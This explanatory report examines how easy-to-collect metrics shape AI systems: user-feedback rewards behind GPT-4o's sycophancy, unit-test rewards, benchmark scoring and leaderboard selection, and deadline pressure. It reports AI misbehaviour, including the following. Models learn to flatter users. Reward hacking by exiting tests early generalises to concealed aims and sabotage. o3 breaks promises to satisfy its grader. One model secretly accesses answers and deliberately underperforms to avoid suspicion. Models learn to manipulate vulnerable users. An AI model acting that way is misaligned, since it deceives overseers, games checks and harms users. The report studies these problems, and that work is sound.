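Neither OpenAI nor the Times reporters mention a fall in usage. The loudest complaints came from users the reporters call the company's most vocal, and HH may well have kept its lead in the figures. OpenAI said in its first statement that it had relied too much on short-term feedback and had not fully considered how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. That could explain why testers and the public judged HH differently, since a compliment may please someone at first but annoy them after many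 repetitions. Most people may also have liked HH while a minority disliked it intensely.

### How a secondary signal can win

A small invented example shows how thumbs-up data could change a model's behaviour without being its main reward. Suppose an honest answer scores 0.8 on the main signal and 0.4 on thumbs-up, while a flattering answer scores 0.6 and 0.9. If *w* is the share of the total weight that thumbs-up carries, the combined scores are

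honest: 0.8(1 − *w*) + 0.4*w* = 0.8 − 0.4*w*

flattering: 0.6(1 − *w*) + 0.9*w* = 0.6 + 0.3*w*

The flattering answer scores higher when 0.7*w* is more than 0.2, which means *w* is above 2/7, or about 29%. The last column of the table shows the mix of answers that would maximize the reward if the starting model gives each answer equally often and β, the weight of the penalty for moving away from that model, is 0.05.

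| Weight on thumbs-up | Honest answer | Flattering answer | Flattering answers per honest one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.76 | 0.63 | 0.07 |
| 20% | 0.72 | 0.66 | 0.3 |
| 30% | 0.68 | 0.69 | 1.2 |
| 50% | 0.60 | 0.75 | 20 |

As thumbs-up ratings get more weight, the scores change gradually but the model's behaviour changes sharply. When their share of the total weight rises from 20% to 50%, the highest-scoring model goes from mostly honest to almost always flattering.

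The tipping point depends on how far apart the answers are on each signal. If the honest answer leads by *a* on the main signal and the flattering one leads by *b* on thumbs-up, flattery wins when

*w* > *a* / (*a* + *b*)

With *a* = 0.2 and *b* = 0.5, this gives the same 2/7. But if the main signal rated the honest answer at only 0.65, *a* would be 0.05 and flattery would win with just over 9% of the weight on thumbs-up. A signal with a small weight can therefore determine which answer wins when the main signal gives the answers nearly equal scores. This may often happen in emotional conversations, because they have no correct answer to check.

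The example can also show how changes that look harmless separately could favor flattery when combined. Give the main signal a weight of 1 and add thumbs-up at 0.3. The honest answer still scores higher, by 0.92 to 0.87. Now suppose another team lowers the main signal to 0.7 to make room for something on which both answers do equally well, such as up-to-date facts. Without thumbs-up, the honest answer still scores higher, by 0.56 to 0.42. With both changes, the flattering answer scores higher, by 0.69 to 0.68. OpenAI similarly explains that each change had looked beneficial on its own, but that together they weakened the primary reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. The company did test the combined model, but its tests didn't include a measure that would have exposed the flattery.

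### Where the accounts differ

The Times reporters give a simpler cause than OpenAI does. They write that staff examined HH and found that they had put too much weight on exchanges that users liked. OpenAI blames several changes and says that memory may have made sycophancy worse in some cases. The two explanations are still close. The ratio between the weights is what matters in the sum above, so too much weight on thumbs-up and too little on the main signal can be the same mistake.

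The two accounts disagree more seriously about the warnings. OpenAI says that its hands-on testing did not explicitly flag sycophancy and that some testers were more worried about tone and style. Three employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the Model Behavior team had set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. Both could be true if the discussion never made it into the formal test results. But OpenAI's account suggests that the testers had only a vague sense of a problem, while in the reporters' account they had identified it.

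OpenAI also says little about return visits in its postmortem. It lists "usage patterns" among what A/B tests measure and says that users liked the model, but it doesn't mention that HH brought more people back each day, which is central to the newspaper's account. OpenAI described the restored model, GG, as more balanced, but the reporters point out that GG was sycophantic too. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had said that "the last couple of" updates made ChatGPT too flattering. GG also brought gains in maths, science and coding that the company did not want to lose.

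OpenAI wrote its postmortem within a week of the rollback and had an interest in presenting the episode as an honest mistake, but the postmortem was still unusually frank. The software developer Simon Willison had criticized the company's first statement as thin, yet he compared the second to a good report on a service outage (Willison, 2025). The Times investigation draws on more than 40 current and former employees, many of them anonymous, who spoke after families had begun to sue. Both sources describe the same main sequence, in which the numbers were good, testers were uneasy, and OpenAI launched the update. That part is therefore about as well established as a company's internal decision can be.

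OpenAI had also used such signals before it used thumbs-up data. In the Wall Street Journal article *Sam Altman's sprint to correct OpenAI's direction and fend off Google*, Schechner, Jin and Hagey (2025) report that one-click feedback from users had helped make GPT-4o sycophantic. People who worked on the model told them that ChatGPT was showing users pairs of answers millions of times a day, and that OpenAI trained GPT-4o on the users' choices. Staff called the method LUPO, for "local user preference optimization".

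Before GPT-4o's release in 2024, versions trained heavily on user signals showed little improvement on internal tests of science and reasoning, but did far better than expected on LM Arena, a public website where visitors compare two models' answers and vote. According to Schechner and colleagues, this success led engineers to keep using the signals in later updates, although some staff had warned that relying on them too much could make the model unsafe. By April 2025, OpenAI had seen a year of good results from user signals, which probably made a positive A/B test more persuasive than it should have been.

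### What happened to the metric afterwards

In August 2025, OpenAI released GPT-5, which it had trained to be less agreeable. OpenAI reported that the share of sycophantic replies in targeted tests fell from 14.5% for GPT-4o to under 6% for GPT-5, according to *Egy korszak véget ér*, an article on the Hungarian technology site PCWPlus. Many users found the new model cold, and Altman brought GPT-4o back for paying subscribers.

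In October, Turley declared a "Code Orange". He told staff that OpenAI faced its greatest competitive pressure yet and that the safer chatbot wasn't connecting with users, according to four employees who spoke to the Times. A linked memo included a goal of raising daily active users by 5% by the end of the year. The technology newsletter Platformer also reported that goal, and said that ChatGPT's usage had been flat since the summer while Google's Gemini had grown from 450 million monthly users in July to 650 million in October.

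In a "code red" memo at the start of December, Altman delayed other projects, including advertising, to concentrate on ChatGPT (Goldman, 2025, *Sam Altman declares ‘Code Red’ as Google’s Gemini surges*). The Journal reported that he also asked for ChatGPT to improve through "better use of user signals" and wrote that OpenAI should be at the top of rankings like LM Arena. One person who had worked on the model told the Journal that training on these signals had produced a "wow" bump in daily users.

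"Better use" in that phrase could include filtering out flattery. Tangermann, in *Details Emerge on Sam Altman's Panic Sweats*, therefore reads too much into it when he takes it to mean that OpenAI was pursuing engagement even if that meant more sycophancy. OpenAI told Schechner and colleagues that it balances user feedback with expert review, and that it had adjusted its training so that feedback would not become too powerful.

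OpenAI built tests for sycophancy, but seven months after the rollback its chief executive was asking for more from the same kind of data instead of replacing it, because the data worked commercially. That fits a commercial motive better than convenience alone, though the two reinforce each other, since a signal that is easy to collect and also predicts growth is very hard to give up.

Bloomberg's *OpenAI Misses Its Own User and Sales Goals, WSJ Reports* (2026) says ChatGPT missed OpenAI's target of one billion weekly users by the end of 2025. On 13 February 2026, OpenAI retired GPT-4o for good. It cited declining traffic, but The Decoder, a technology news site, points to a Wall Street Journal report that officials had also found the model's potential for harm hard to contain. People inside the company had credited the same model with big jumps in daily users.

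In June, a coalition of U.S. state attorneys general subpoenaed OpenAI for documents on user engagement and retention, among other subjects, according to Reuters' *OpenAI under investigation by group of state attorneys general, source says* (2026). Engadget's *OpenAI is facing investigation from a group of state attorneys general* adds that the request covered sycophancy. In October, eight states sued, alleging that OpenAI made ChatGPT agreeable and engaging to win users' trust, then abused that trust by reinforcing delusions and giving dangerous medical advice, according to *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026). OpenAI replied that it has industry-leading protections for young users and keeps adding safeguards.

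No court has ruled on these allegations, but they could still change companies' calculations. They follow an $18 billion settlement by Meta, Facebook's owner, over children's safety (Levy, 2026, *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults*). In the toy rule from the start of this report, the prospect of a similar payout raises *s*, the share of the harm a team has to answer for.

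No 2026 report seems to reveal how much weight OpenAI now gives user feedback in training. Even the number of users is uncertain. OpenAI reports 1.2 billion weekly users, but Radar Digital's *OpenAI questioned over number of ChatGPT users* points out that one person with several accounts or devices can be counted more than once.

### The case for listening to users

OpenAI defends its use of return visits as a measure. A spokesperson told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the company watches them because they show ChatGPT is "useful enough to come back to". Bing's experience and the close agreement between short and long tests at Netflix support the idea that people return to things that help them. A user who gets bad advice about a spreadsheet, for example, will probably go elsewhere. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) also presents data showing that people use ChatGPT more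 often over time and for a wider range of tasks, which looks more like growing usefulness than compulsion.

Ignoring users would also be a mistake, because experts can prefer a model that ordinary people find slow, cold or unhelpful. OpenAI's reasoning models, for example, were good at hard questions but less suited to drafting an email. A thumbs-down can also reveal a fault that nobody thought to test for. And adults may reasonably object when a company decides that the answers they like are bad for them.

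The defence is weakest when people turn to a chatbot for comfort or approval. In the study by OpenAI and MIT, the people who used ChatGPT most had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. This doesn't show that heavy use harmed them, since lonely people may talk to it more. Either way, high usage is a bad sign for these people.

Controlled experiments give stronger evidence. In a 2025 paper, Myra Cheng and colleagues had people discuss personal conflicts with either a sycophantic or a less agreeable chatbot. Those who talked to the sycophantic one became more convinced that they were right and less willing to make peace. They also rated its answers higher, trusted it more and were more willing to use it again. Thumbs-up and return visits would both have favoured the chatbot that gave worse help.

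Averages can also hide serious harm to a few people. After GPT-5's release, OpenAI estimated that 0.07% of users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, which would be 560,000 out of 800 million. In an A/B test with 100,000 users per version, that is 70 people. If a new version doubled the number to 140 and all 70 extra people began to visit every day, the daily return rate would rise by up to 0.07 percentage points, so the harm would show up as a tiny improvement.

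Training can make this worse by teaching a model to treat such people differently. In a 2024 paper, Marcus Williams, Micah Carroll and colleagues trained language models on thumbs-up feedback from simulated users. Even when only 2% of these users were easy to manipulate, the models learned to identify and manipulate them while behaving properly with everyone else. Simulated users are cruder than real ones, but the experiment shows that a good average score, or a spot check on typical users, could miss the problem.

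### Ranking by something other than engagement

Most of the evidence on alternatives comes from social media feeds. In a study published in 2025, Smitha Milli and colleagues compared the posts Twitter's engagement-based ranking showed people with the posts they would have seen in chronological order. The engagement-based ranking showed more angry posts and more posts hostile to political opponents, and users did not prefer the political posts it selected. When the researchers instead ranked posts by what users said they wanted to see, anger and hostility fell, but people also saw fewer posts from the other political side.

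Tiziano Piccardi and colleagues tested the effect on people's attitudes in a 2025 paper in *Science*. They built a browser extension that used a language model to find posts expressing hostility to political opponents or to democratic norms, and moved those posts up or down in the feeds of 1,256 users of X (formerly Twitter). After ten days, people who saw fewer such posts felt about two points warmer towards the other party on a 100-point scale, and people who saw more felt about two points colder. The shift is small, but the researchers produced it without the company's help and without using clicks or likes as a signal.

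Companies may not have to give up growth to use such signals. In a 2024 review based on public evidence and a workshop with industry experts, Tom Cunningham and colleagues concluded that ranking by predicted engagement keeps users on a platform, but that adding measures of quality and surveys about individual posts keeps more of them. They also found that changes to ranking seldom affect well-being or polarization enough to be detected in an ordinary trial. A team that switches to a better signal may therefore have to defend it without being able to show that it improved well-being or reduced polarization.

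Chatbots need a different kind of survey. After the rollback, OpenAI said it would weigh long-term user satisfaction heavily, which should filter out flattery that people soon tire of. But satisfaction is still the user's own judgment, and the people in Cheng and colleagues' experiments were satisfied with advice that made them less willing to repair a relationship. Asking users later what happened, such as whether they had made up with the other person, would come closer to measuring whether the chatbot helped. However, fewer people would answer, and their answers would arrive weeks later than a thumbs-up.

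## Rewards and benchmarks that can be graded automatically

Users supply thumbs-up ratings for free, but scores are even easier to get when a program can check the result of a task. If a model writes a function, the program can run unit tests, which compare the function's outputs on sample inputs with the correct ones. If the model solves a maths problem, the program can compare its final answer with an answer key. Training on such scores is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR).

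In a common training method, the model attempts the same problem several times, for example eight, and the grader scores each attempt 1 or 0. If two attempts pass, the average score is 0.25. Training then makes the two successful attempts more likely, because each scored 0.75 above the average, and the six failures slightly less likely, because each scored 0.25 below it. If all eight pass or all eight fail, every score equals the average and the model learns nothing from the problem. Developers therefore need many problems that the model solves only some of the time.

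Only a program can grade attempts on this scale. Suppose a model makes 16 attempts at each of 10,000 problems in a single pass. An engineer who spent ten minutes judging each of the 160,000 attempts would need more than 13 years of full-time work, while a computer can run a typical set of unit tests in seconds. Developers therefore look for tasks that come with a grader. Coding and mathematics probably get more of this training than documentation partly because nobody can easily write a unit test for good documentation, although strong demand for coding tools is another reason.

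### What unit tests miss

A coding agent can pass every test while writing a function that no colleague can read, claiming to have checked something it never looked at, or deleting a file that the tests don't use. If the reward depends only on the tests, it is 1 in each of these cases, the same as for clean and honest work.

METR's *Research Update* (2025) looked at how much this matters for real software. METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, gave an agent running on Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet 18 tasks from two large open-source projects. The agent's code passed all of the original human authors' tests, which the agent never saw, 38% of the time. METR's staff then read 15 of the submissions, each for a different task, and found that none could be merged (added to the project's official code) without substantial extra work.

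Only four of the 15 had passed the tests, so the sample is tiny. All four lacked adequate tests of their own, three had poor documentation, three had formatting problems, and one had errors in its core function. METR estimated that fixing each one would take a person 26 minutes on average, about a third of the time people had taken to do the tasks from scratch. Apart from errors in the core function, most of these faults were about as common in code that passed as in code that failed, which suggests that the test results did little to predict them.

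METR's *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) made a similar comparison on a larger scale. (A PR, or pull request, is a proposed change to a project's code.) It used SWE-bench Verified, a popular benchmark that uses unit tests to grade solutions to 500 problems from open-source projects. Four maintainers, who decide what goes into a project, reviewed 296 submissions by five AI models. Two of them work on the Python library scikit-learn. METR did not tell the maintainers whether a person or an AI had written the code.

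The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written changes that the projects had merged, and accepted only 68% of them. METR used this figure to correct for the reviewers' strictness, so a model with 34% of its submissions accepted would get a corrected score of 34 / 68 = 50%. Even after this correction, the maintainers' scores were on average 24 points lower than the automatic ones, and roughly half of the submissions that passed the tests were not good enough to merge. Some of the rejected code was only untidy, but some broke other parts of the project or failed to solve the problem.

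The models had one attempt and no feedback, whereas a human contributor can usually revise. METR thinks better instructions could fix many of the faults. The newest model tested was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025, and current models may do better.

If training mainly improves what tests check, test scores should rise faster than scores from maintainers. They did, by about 10 points a year, but METR considers this weak evidence. When it counted only models that led the benchmark at their release, the difference shrank to about 4 points, far less than the margin of error.

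### Cheating the grader

In coding tasks, reward hacking can mean fooling the tests instead of solving the problem. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (November 2025), Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic studied what else a model learns when it does this. They gave a model information about ways to cheat, then trained it on coding tasks from Anthropic's own training that they knew were vulnerable to cheating. One trick was to make the program exit with a "success" signal before any test could fail. Such tricks earned reward, and the model learned to use them.

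At about the same time, the model began to misbehave in situations unrelated to unit tests. When the researchers asked about its goals, half of its responses included reasoning about how to appear well-behaved while hiding other aims. When they asked it to work on code for detecting reward hacking, it tried to sabotage the code 12% of the time. Standard safety training with chat-style prompts made it behave well in chats, but it still misbehaved when working as an agent.

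A much simpler remedy was to tell the model during training that cheating was acceptable in this setting. It kept cheating, but the wider misbehaviour fell by 75% to 90%, presumably because the model no longer learned to link high scores with breaking rules. Since Anthropic picked vulnerable tasks and described the tricks in advance, the study shows what a weak grader can lead to but doesn't measure how often this happens in ordinary training.

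### Siding with the grader

Even a model that never cheats may have learned to do what it expects the grader to reward instead of what its developers want. When both lead to the same behavior, nobody can tell which it learned by watching it. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) separated the two by changing a model's beliefs. The researchers, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, used versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at four points during its reinforcement learning.

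The researchers had a language model write thousands of fictional memos, news stories, textbooks and other documents. In one set, OpenAI's grader rewards finishing a task at any cost, while OpenAI's leadership insists on honesty. In the other set, the two are swapped. The researchers trained one copy of o3 on each set, then gave both copies the same coding job. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, then choose between keeping the promise and finishing the job. The table shows how often it broke the promise.

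| Version of o3 | Grader rewards finishing, leadership wants honesty | Grader rewards honesty, leadership wants the task finished | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

A model that followed only the leadership would do the opposite, breaking its promise more often in the second column. The late version of o3 followed the grader instead, and sometimes wrote in its reasoning that it was doing so. The results were similar in a second test, where the model could finish its task only by falsifying a report.

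The swap matters because changing only the grader's preference would be ambiguous. A model that reads that the grader likes a certain style of code might infer that users like it too, and adopt that style for their sake. The researchers saw this kind of inference in early trials.

They also tested harmless choices, such as single or double quotation marks, where the grader's preference conflicted with what users, OpenAI's leadership or a fictional European law called for. Averaged over 14 coding tests, o3's tendency to follow the grader grew during training, while how it weighed the other three against each other changed little. The growth was clear on some tests and uncertain on others.

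The effect was larger in models that had already learned to cheat. Redwood Research, a nonprofit, had trained two openly available models on coding tasks with unit tests, and both had learned to edit the test files. Swapping the grader's supposed preference shifted the coding style of one, gpt-oss-120b, by an average of 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the original model. For the other, Kimi K2.5, the shift rose from 2 points to 15.

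This evidence comes from a single training run, mostly on short programming tasks. The o3 versions had no safety training, so these are not results for the o3 that OpenAI released. The fictional documents may also have had unintended effects on the models. The researchers tested the method on models they had trained to please either the grader, users or OpenAI's leadership. It usually identified whom a model was trained to please, but on three of four tests it showed the user-pleasing model slightly favouring the grader.

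Newer models have also targeted their graders. Højmark and colleagues cite METR's June 2026 evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, in which the model submitted code designed to reveal information about hidden tests. METR detected more cheating than in any other public model it had evaluated with the same set-up. In another case they cite, a Claude Mythos model gained access to the correct answers without permission, then deliberately submitted a worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks".

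A team might respond by adding a test for honesty, which would help if it covered the situations that matter. But a model that does whatever its grader rewards may be honest only where it expects to be checked.

### Exams that reward guessing

Developers also use automatic graders to judge finished models. Usually, a correct answer earns one point and anything else earns none. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) argues that this encourages models to make things up. A model that is 20% sure of an answer earns 0.2 points on average if it guesses and 0 if it says "I don't know".

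They propose taking points off for wrong answers. If a wrong answer costs *k* points and the model has a probability *p* of being right, a guess earns *p* − (1 − *p*) × *k* on average. This is better than nothing when

*p* > *k* / (1 + *k*)

| Points lost for a wrong answer | Guessing pays if the model is more than | Average for a guess at 20% confidence | Average for a guess at 80% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
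| 0 | 0% sure | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| 1 | 50% sure | −0.6 | 0.6 |
| 3 | 75% sure | −2.2 | 0.2 |
| 9 | 90% sure | −7.0 | −1.0 |

The penalty for wrong answers can change which of two models ranks higher. Two models might both reliably answer the same 60 questions out of 100 and have a 20% chance of guessing each of the others correctly. The first abstains on the other 40 and scores 60. The second guesses, gets eight of them right on average, and scores 68. If the benchmark deducts 3 points for each wrong answer, the first model still scores 60, but the second loses 96 points for its 32 mistakes and scores −28.

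Kalai and colleagues checked ten popular benchmarks, including SWE-bench, and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, may give some credit, but perhaps less than for a fair answer that contains made-up facts. They conclude that adding another test for false statements would achieve little while most major benchmarks still reward guessing. They want existing benchmarks changed to penalize wrong answers, with the penalties stated in the instructions so that a model can adjust how sure it needs to be before answering.

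Three of the four researchers work at OpenAI, which has an interest in blaming the benchmarks. Their arithmetic is sound, but it shows only what a model would do if it were optimized solely for benchmark scores. A company can train on a reward that differs from the benchmark scores it reports, and companies seem to make different choices. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), an annual collection of data on AI, includes results from AA-Omniscience, a benchmark that penalizes wrong answers but not refusals. The hallucination rate, which is how often a model gave a wrong answer instead of declining when it didn't answer correctly, ranged from 22% to 94% across 26 models. Their developers all face much the same public benchmarks, so right-or-wrong scoring can't be the whole explanation.

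A penalty takes almost no extra work to calculate, so grading convenience doesn't explain why benchmarks leave it out. A more likely reason is that penalized scores can't be compared with years of published scores, the same problem that keeps quadratic weighted kappa in use for essay scoring.

### Where benchmark questions come from

People who build benchmarks also often start with whatever questions are available. In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) had 29 experts review 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences between 2018 and 2024. They found that 12.3% consisted entirely of convenience samples, meaning questions the builders used because they were easy to get, and another 27.0% used convenience samples in part.

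The researchers give the example of reusing questions from AIME, an American school mathematics competition. AIME doesn't allow calculators, so its questions use numbers that are easy to work with by hand. A model's score on them doesn't show how well it handles larger numbers, which language models find difficult. The questions would suit a benchmark of competition maths, but not one presented as a measure of mathematical reasoning in general.

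Builders also prefer scoring rules that a program can apply. About 81% of the benchmarks used exact matching, in which an answer counts only if it is the same as the stored one, and 41% used nothing else. Only 13% used human ratings, and fewer than 2% used them alone. Less than a tenth set complete real-world tasks. These figures fit the idea that builders choose what is easy to grade, but the review looked at published papers, not at the builders' reasons.

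A lack of time or money can't explain everything the reviewers found. Only 16% of the benchmarks used statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty to compare models, though these need a few lines of code and no new data. If a model answers 70 of 100 questions correctly, the margin of error is about 9 points either way, so a model that answers 74 correctly isn't necessarily better. The builders may not have known how to calculate this, or may have expected readers not to ask for it.

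Many builders do make an effort to validate their benchmarks. Around 53% of the papers gave some evidence that their benchmark measured what it was meant to, and more than half of the benchmarks included questions chosen to cover a defined range of tasks. The reviewers' judgements were uncertain, though, with an average kappa of only 0.52 for agreement on 46 papers that two people reviewed.

Benchmarks from after 2024 may be better, but recent checks aren't reassuring. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, has begun to publish reviews of individual benchmarks. In October 2026, it rated one as verified and three as flawed, and lacked the information to judge four others (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*).

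### Choosing which score to publish

A developer can improve its published score on LM Arena (formerly Chatbot Arena) by testing many versions of a model and publishing only the best result. Visitors to this website vote between two models' answers. *Peeking Behind Closed Doors* (2025) explains that the site hides the models' names from voters and turns the votes into ratings like those of chess players. The graders are people, but the developer doesn't have to recruit or pay them, so the score is nearly as convenient as one from a program.

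*The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) found that a handful of companies could privately test several versions of a model on Chatbot Arena before a public release and withdraw scores they didn't want. Meta tested 27 versions in the period before it released Llama 4. Even if all 27 were equally good, luck alone would make the top version's rating about two standard errors too high. If the versions do differ, the developer will also tend to pick the one the site's visitors prefer, which may not be the best for other purposes.

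Meta's public entry was an experimental version of Llama 4 tuned for conversation, and it reached second place. TechCrunch reported in April 2025 that the version people could download came 32nd when the site tested it. Anyone who chose Llama 4 because of its second-place ranking would have got the lower-ranked model.

Developers can also use data from the site to improve their scores, and companies with proprietary models received more of it than open-source developers did. *The Leaderboard Illusion* estimates that even limited extra data could raise a model's score on ArenaHard, a related test set, by up to 112% in relative terms, which would turn a score of 20% into about 42%. Some of the improvement might carry over to other uses, but the researchers conclude that the overall effect is overfitting to the site.

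Convenience explains little of Meta's behaviour, because preparing 27 versions of a model is a lot of work. The commercial value of a high ranking explains it better. Convenience matters more for people who rely on the ranking, because looking up one number is much easier than testing several models on their own work.

### Safety scores beside capability scores

Companies usually publish benchmark results with each new model. Stanford HAI compared what the developers of seven leading models reported on nine capability benchmarks, such as SWE-bench Verified, and nine benchmarks for safety and related qualities. The developers reported 36 of the 63 possible capability results, but only 5 of the 63 safety results. Claude Opus 4.5 was the only model with results on more than two of the safety benchmarks.

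Automatic grading can't explain this difference. Two of the neglected benchmarks, BBQ (which tests for social bias) and WMDP (which tests for knowledge useful in making weapons), are multiple-choice tests that a program can easily grade. Commercial incentives are a better explanation, because a high coding score attracts customers, while a safety score may only give critics something to cite.

The companies may still have run the tests whose results are missing. Stanford HAI notes that they run internal safety evaluations but rarely publish them in a form that outsiders can compare. It also notes that some qualities are hard to reduce to a general score. A measure of fairness that suits a hiring tool may not suit a medical one. That is a reasonable defence for leaving out fairness results, but a weaker one for leaving out results on whether a model helps with clearly dangerous requests, which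 can be tested in much the same way for every chatbot.

### Where people still grade by hand

Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) argue in *We tried to automate Epoch* that benchmarks overstate how useful AI is at work, partly because they favour tasks that are easy to grade. Epoch AI therefore gave six models 11 tasks from its own staff's work, such as designing graphics and drafting short research articles, and judged the results as it would judge an employee's. This took more effort than running a standard benchmark. The leading models in October 2026, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met about 65% of the criteria on average.

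A second round in November included newer models. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) reports that none of six models met Epoch's standard for employees on any task. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, 17 points below Claude Fable 5.2, although the two are roughly level on Epoch's index of benchmark results. Hand grading therefore revealed a difference that did not show up in the benchmark results. But the tasks are few and come from a single employer, so part of the 17-point gap may be due to which tasks Epoch chose.

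Many companies also grade by hand. *Measuring Agents in Production* (2025) surveyed people who build AI agents and received 306 valid responses. Of these, 86 described a system in use or in a pilot, and about 74% of those systems depended mainly on human evaluation. Far more of these teams would have automated their grading if convenience always determined the choice.

Two explanations could reconcile this with the rest of the evidence. First, many business tasks, such as answering an insurance customer, have no ready-made grader. Asking a colleague to read some answers may be less work than building one, so human evaluation can be the convenient choice. Second, about 70% of the teams used existing models without further training. The companies that trained those models may have relied heavily on automatic rewards, in which case teams that check by hand are still working with models shaped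 by those rewards.

The survey is still evidence against the simple claim that engineers always pick the most convenient score. Its respondents came mainly from AI events, an online course and professional networks, so it may overrepresent careful teams. Respondents also reported what their teams rely on, but not how many outputs they read or whether a bad result would stop a release.

### Why automatic graders are worth keeping

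Automatic grading is much more consistent than grading by human experts. The same tests normally give the same code the same result, and an outsider can rerun them to check a company's claim. Maintainers in METR's study, by contrast, rejected 32% of changes that their own projects had merged. Tests can also reject good work, but this seems to be rare on SWE-bench Verified. When maintainers looked at code that had failed the tests, METR found valid solutions for only one of 27 problems.

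Automatic grading is also cheaper, so evaluations can cover more problems. METR's maintainers covered 95 of the benchmark's 500 problems and Epoch's staff graded 11 tasks, while a program can test every new model on all 500 problems. Small teams and outside researchers benefit most because they can't afford panels of experts.

A model also can't pass unit tests through flattery, whereas the April 2025 version of GPT-4o did well with users partly because it praised them. A model can still cheat on a test, for example by editing the test file. An engineer who notices can block access to the file in all later runs, but has no comparable way to stop people from enjoying praise.

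The advantage is greatest when the check closely matches the goal. Comparing a sum with the right answer measures almost exactly what people want, but passing tests is necessary and not sufficient for software that others can maintain. METR raises the possibility of using language models to grade qualities such as readability. They are much cheaper than human graders, but Kalai and colleagues note that language models used to grade benchmarks may sometimes accept a wrong answer because it sounds convincing.

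A team can also combine the two kinds of grading. The 160,000 attempts in the example at the start of this section are too many to read, but the team can read a random 200 of those that passed. Reading them at ten minutes each would take about 33 hours and let the team estimate, to within about 7 percentage points, what share of the passing code is good enough to merge.

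## Deadlines and demonstrations

A team with a month until its release can spare four working days to read 200 of its model's coding attempts. If management moves the release to the day after tomorrow, the team will probably still run its unit tests, which take minutes, and skip the reading.

Teams facing a deadline tend to drop the slowest measurements first. Suppose a team is building a chatbot that gives advice, and plans four checks. Automatic tests take an hour, an expert review of sample conversations takes four days, an A/B test takes two weeks, and a survey of users on whether the advice worked has to wait two months. With ten weeks left, the team can do all four. With three weeks it has to drop the survey, with one week it also drops the A/B test, and with two days it has only the automatic tests. The team then decides whether to release the chatbot based on those tests, although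 nobody argued that they were the best measure of good advice.

Slower measurements aren't always better. OpenAI's testers sensed a problem with the April 2025 update of GPT-4o by talking to it, while the slower A/B test favoured the update. But some outcomes, such as whether advice helped, take time to appear, so adding staff won't make them measurable in a week.

A product may be intended for millions of people in very different situations, but its demonstration may be for one executive who sees it for half an hour. The team then has a reason to work on whatever that executive will notice.

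### Why effort moves to the measured task

In *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991) worked out what happens when an employer can measure only part of a job. One of their examples is a proposal to pay teachers according to their pupils' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder, while opponents expected teachers to neglect curiosity, creative thinking and writing in favor of the narrow skills on the test.

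In a simple version of the model, a worker has two tasks and the employer can measure only one. The worker gets a fixed wage plus a bonus of *b* for each unit of the measured result. If each hour on the measured task produces one unit on average, the job is worth this much to the worker:

fixed wage + *b* × hours on the measured task − C(total hours) − ½*rb*²*V*

C is the personal cost of working, which depends only on total hours. The last term is the cost of an uncertain income, where *r* measures the worker's dislike of risk and *V* is the variance of the measurement error.

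Suppose the worker moves one hour from the unmeasured task to the measured one. Total hours stay the same, so C doesn't change, and neither does the last term, but the bonus rises by *b*. However small *b* is, the worker gains by moving every hour. Without a bonus, the worker has no reason to prefer either task and may as well divide the time as the employer asks. Holmstrom and Milgrom therefore show that a fixed wage can be the best contract even when the employer has a good measure of one task.

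For example, an engineer might divide 32 hours between improving a model's accuracy and checking whether its target variable measures what it is supposed to. Suppose the value of each kind of work is the square root of the hours spent on it, so the first few hours on each add the most value. If offered a bonus for accuracy, the engineer works four extra hours but stops checking the target.

| Pay | Hours on accuracy | Hours on checking the target | Total value |
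|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed wage | 16 | 16 | 4 + 4 = 8 |
| Bonus for accuracy | 36 | 0 | 6 + 0 = 6 |

The part that the employer can measure rises by half, from 4 to 6, while the total falls by a quarter.

The model doesn't include deadlines, but a deadline can work much like the bonus because everyone can see whether a team launched on time, while hardly anyone can see whether it checked its target properly. Real engineers won't move every hour away from checking, since many take pride in careful work or expect blame if the product fails. The model therefore predicts the direction of the effect better than its size.

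Holmstrom and Milgrom also suggest putting the easily measured tasks in one job and the others in another. Companies do something like this when they set up a separate team for fairness or AI ethics. But that team's work has little value if the people building the product don't act on it.

### What practitioners say about product timelines

For *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (2023), Ali, Christin and colleagues interviewed 25 people, mostly current or former members of AI ethics teams at technology companies. The interviewees described most product teams as friendly but hurried. One summed up a typical response as "We don't have time for this, we have to get to launch". Leaders set the launch dates, and product managers decided whether the schedule had room for ethics work.

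Product teams often asked for a review only after they had trained the model, when any change meant rushing before the launch. Interviewees had better experiences when they joined during the design stage. One of them asked why the team had come to ethics review so late. A team that has six months and asks for a review in the last week has enough time overall, but has scheduled the review when a deadline is most likely to leave no time for it.

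Ethics staff also had to meet a high standard of proof. An intern at a company that depended on user engagement helped study whether to slow down some uses of its AI products. His team had to show convincingly that the company would lose more money by doing nothing than by making the change. He saw no evidence that strong while he was there, and Ali and colleagues note that without it, the company kept favouring engagement.

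Madaio et al. (2021) worked with 33 practitioners from ten teams that built products such as chatbots, text prediction and fraud detection. In workshops, seven teams planned evaluations that would report performance separately for different groups of people. A product manager said the company was launching in many places and languages at once and that "we are being asked to ship more faster".

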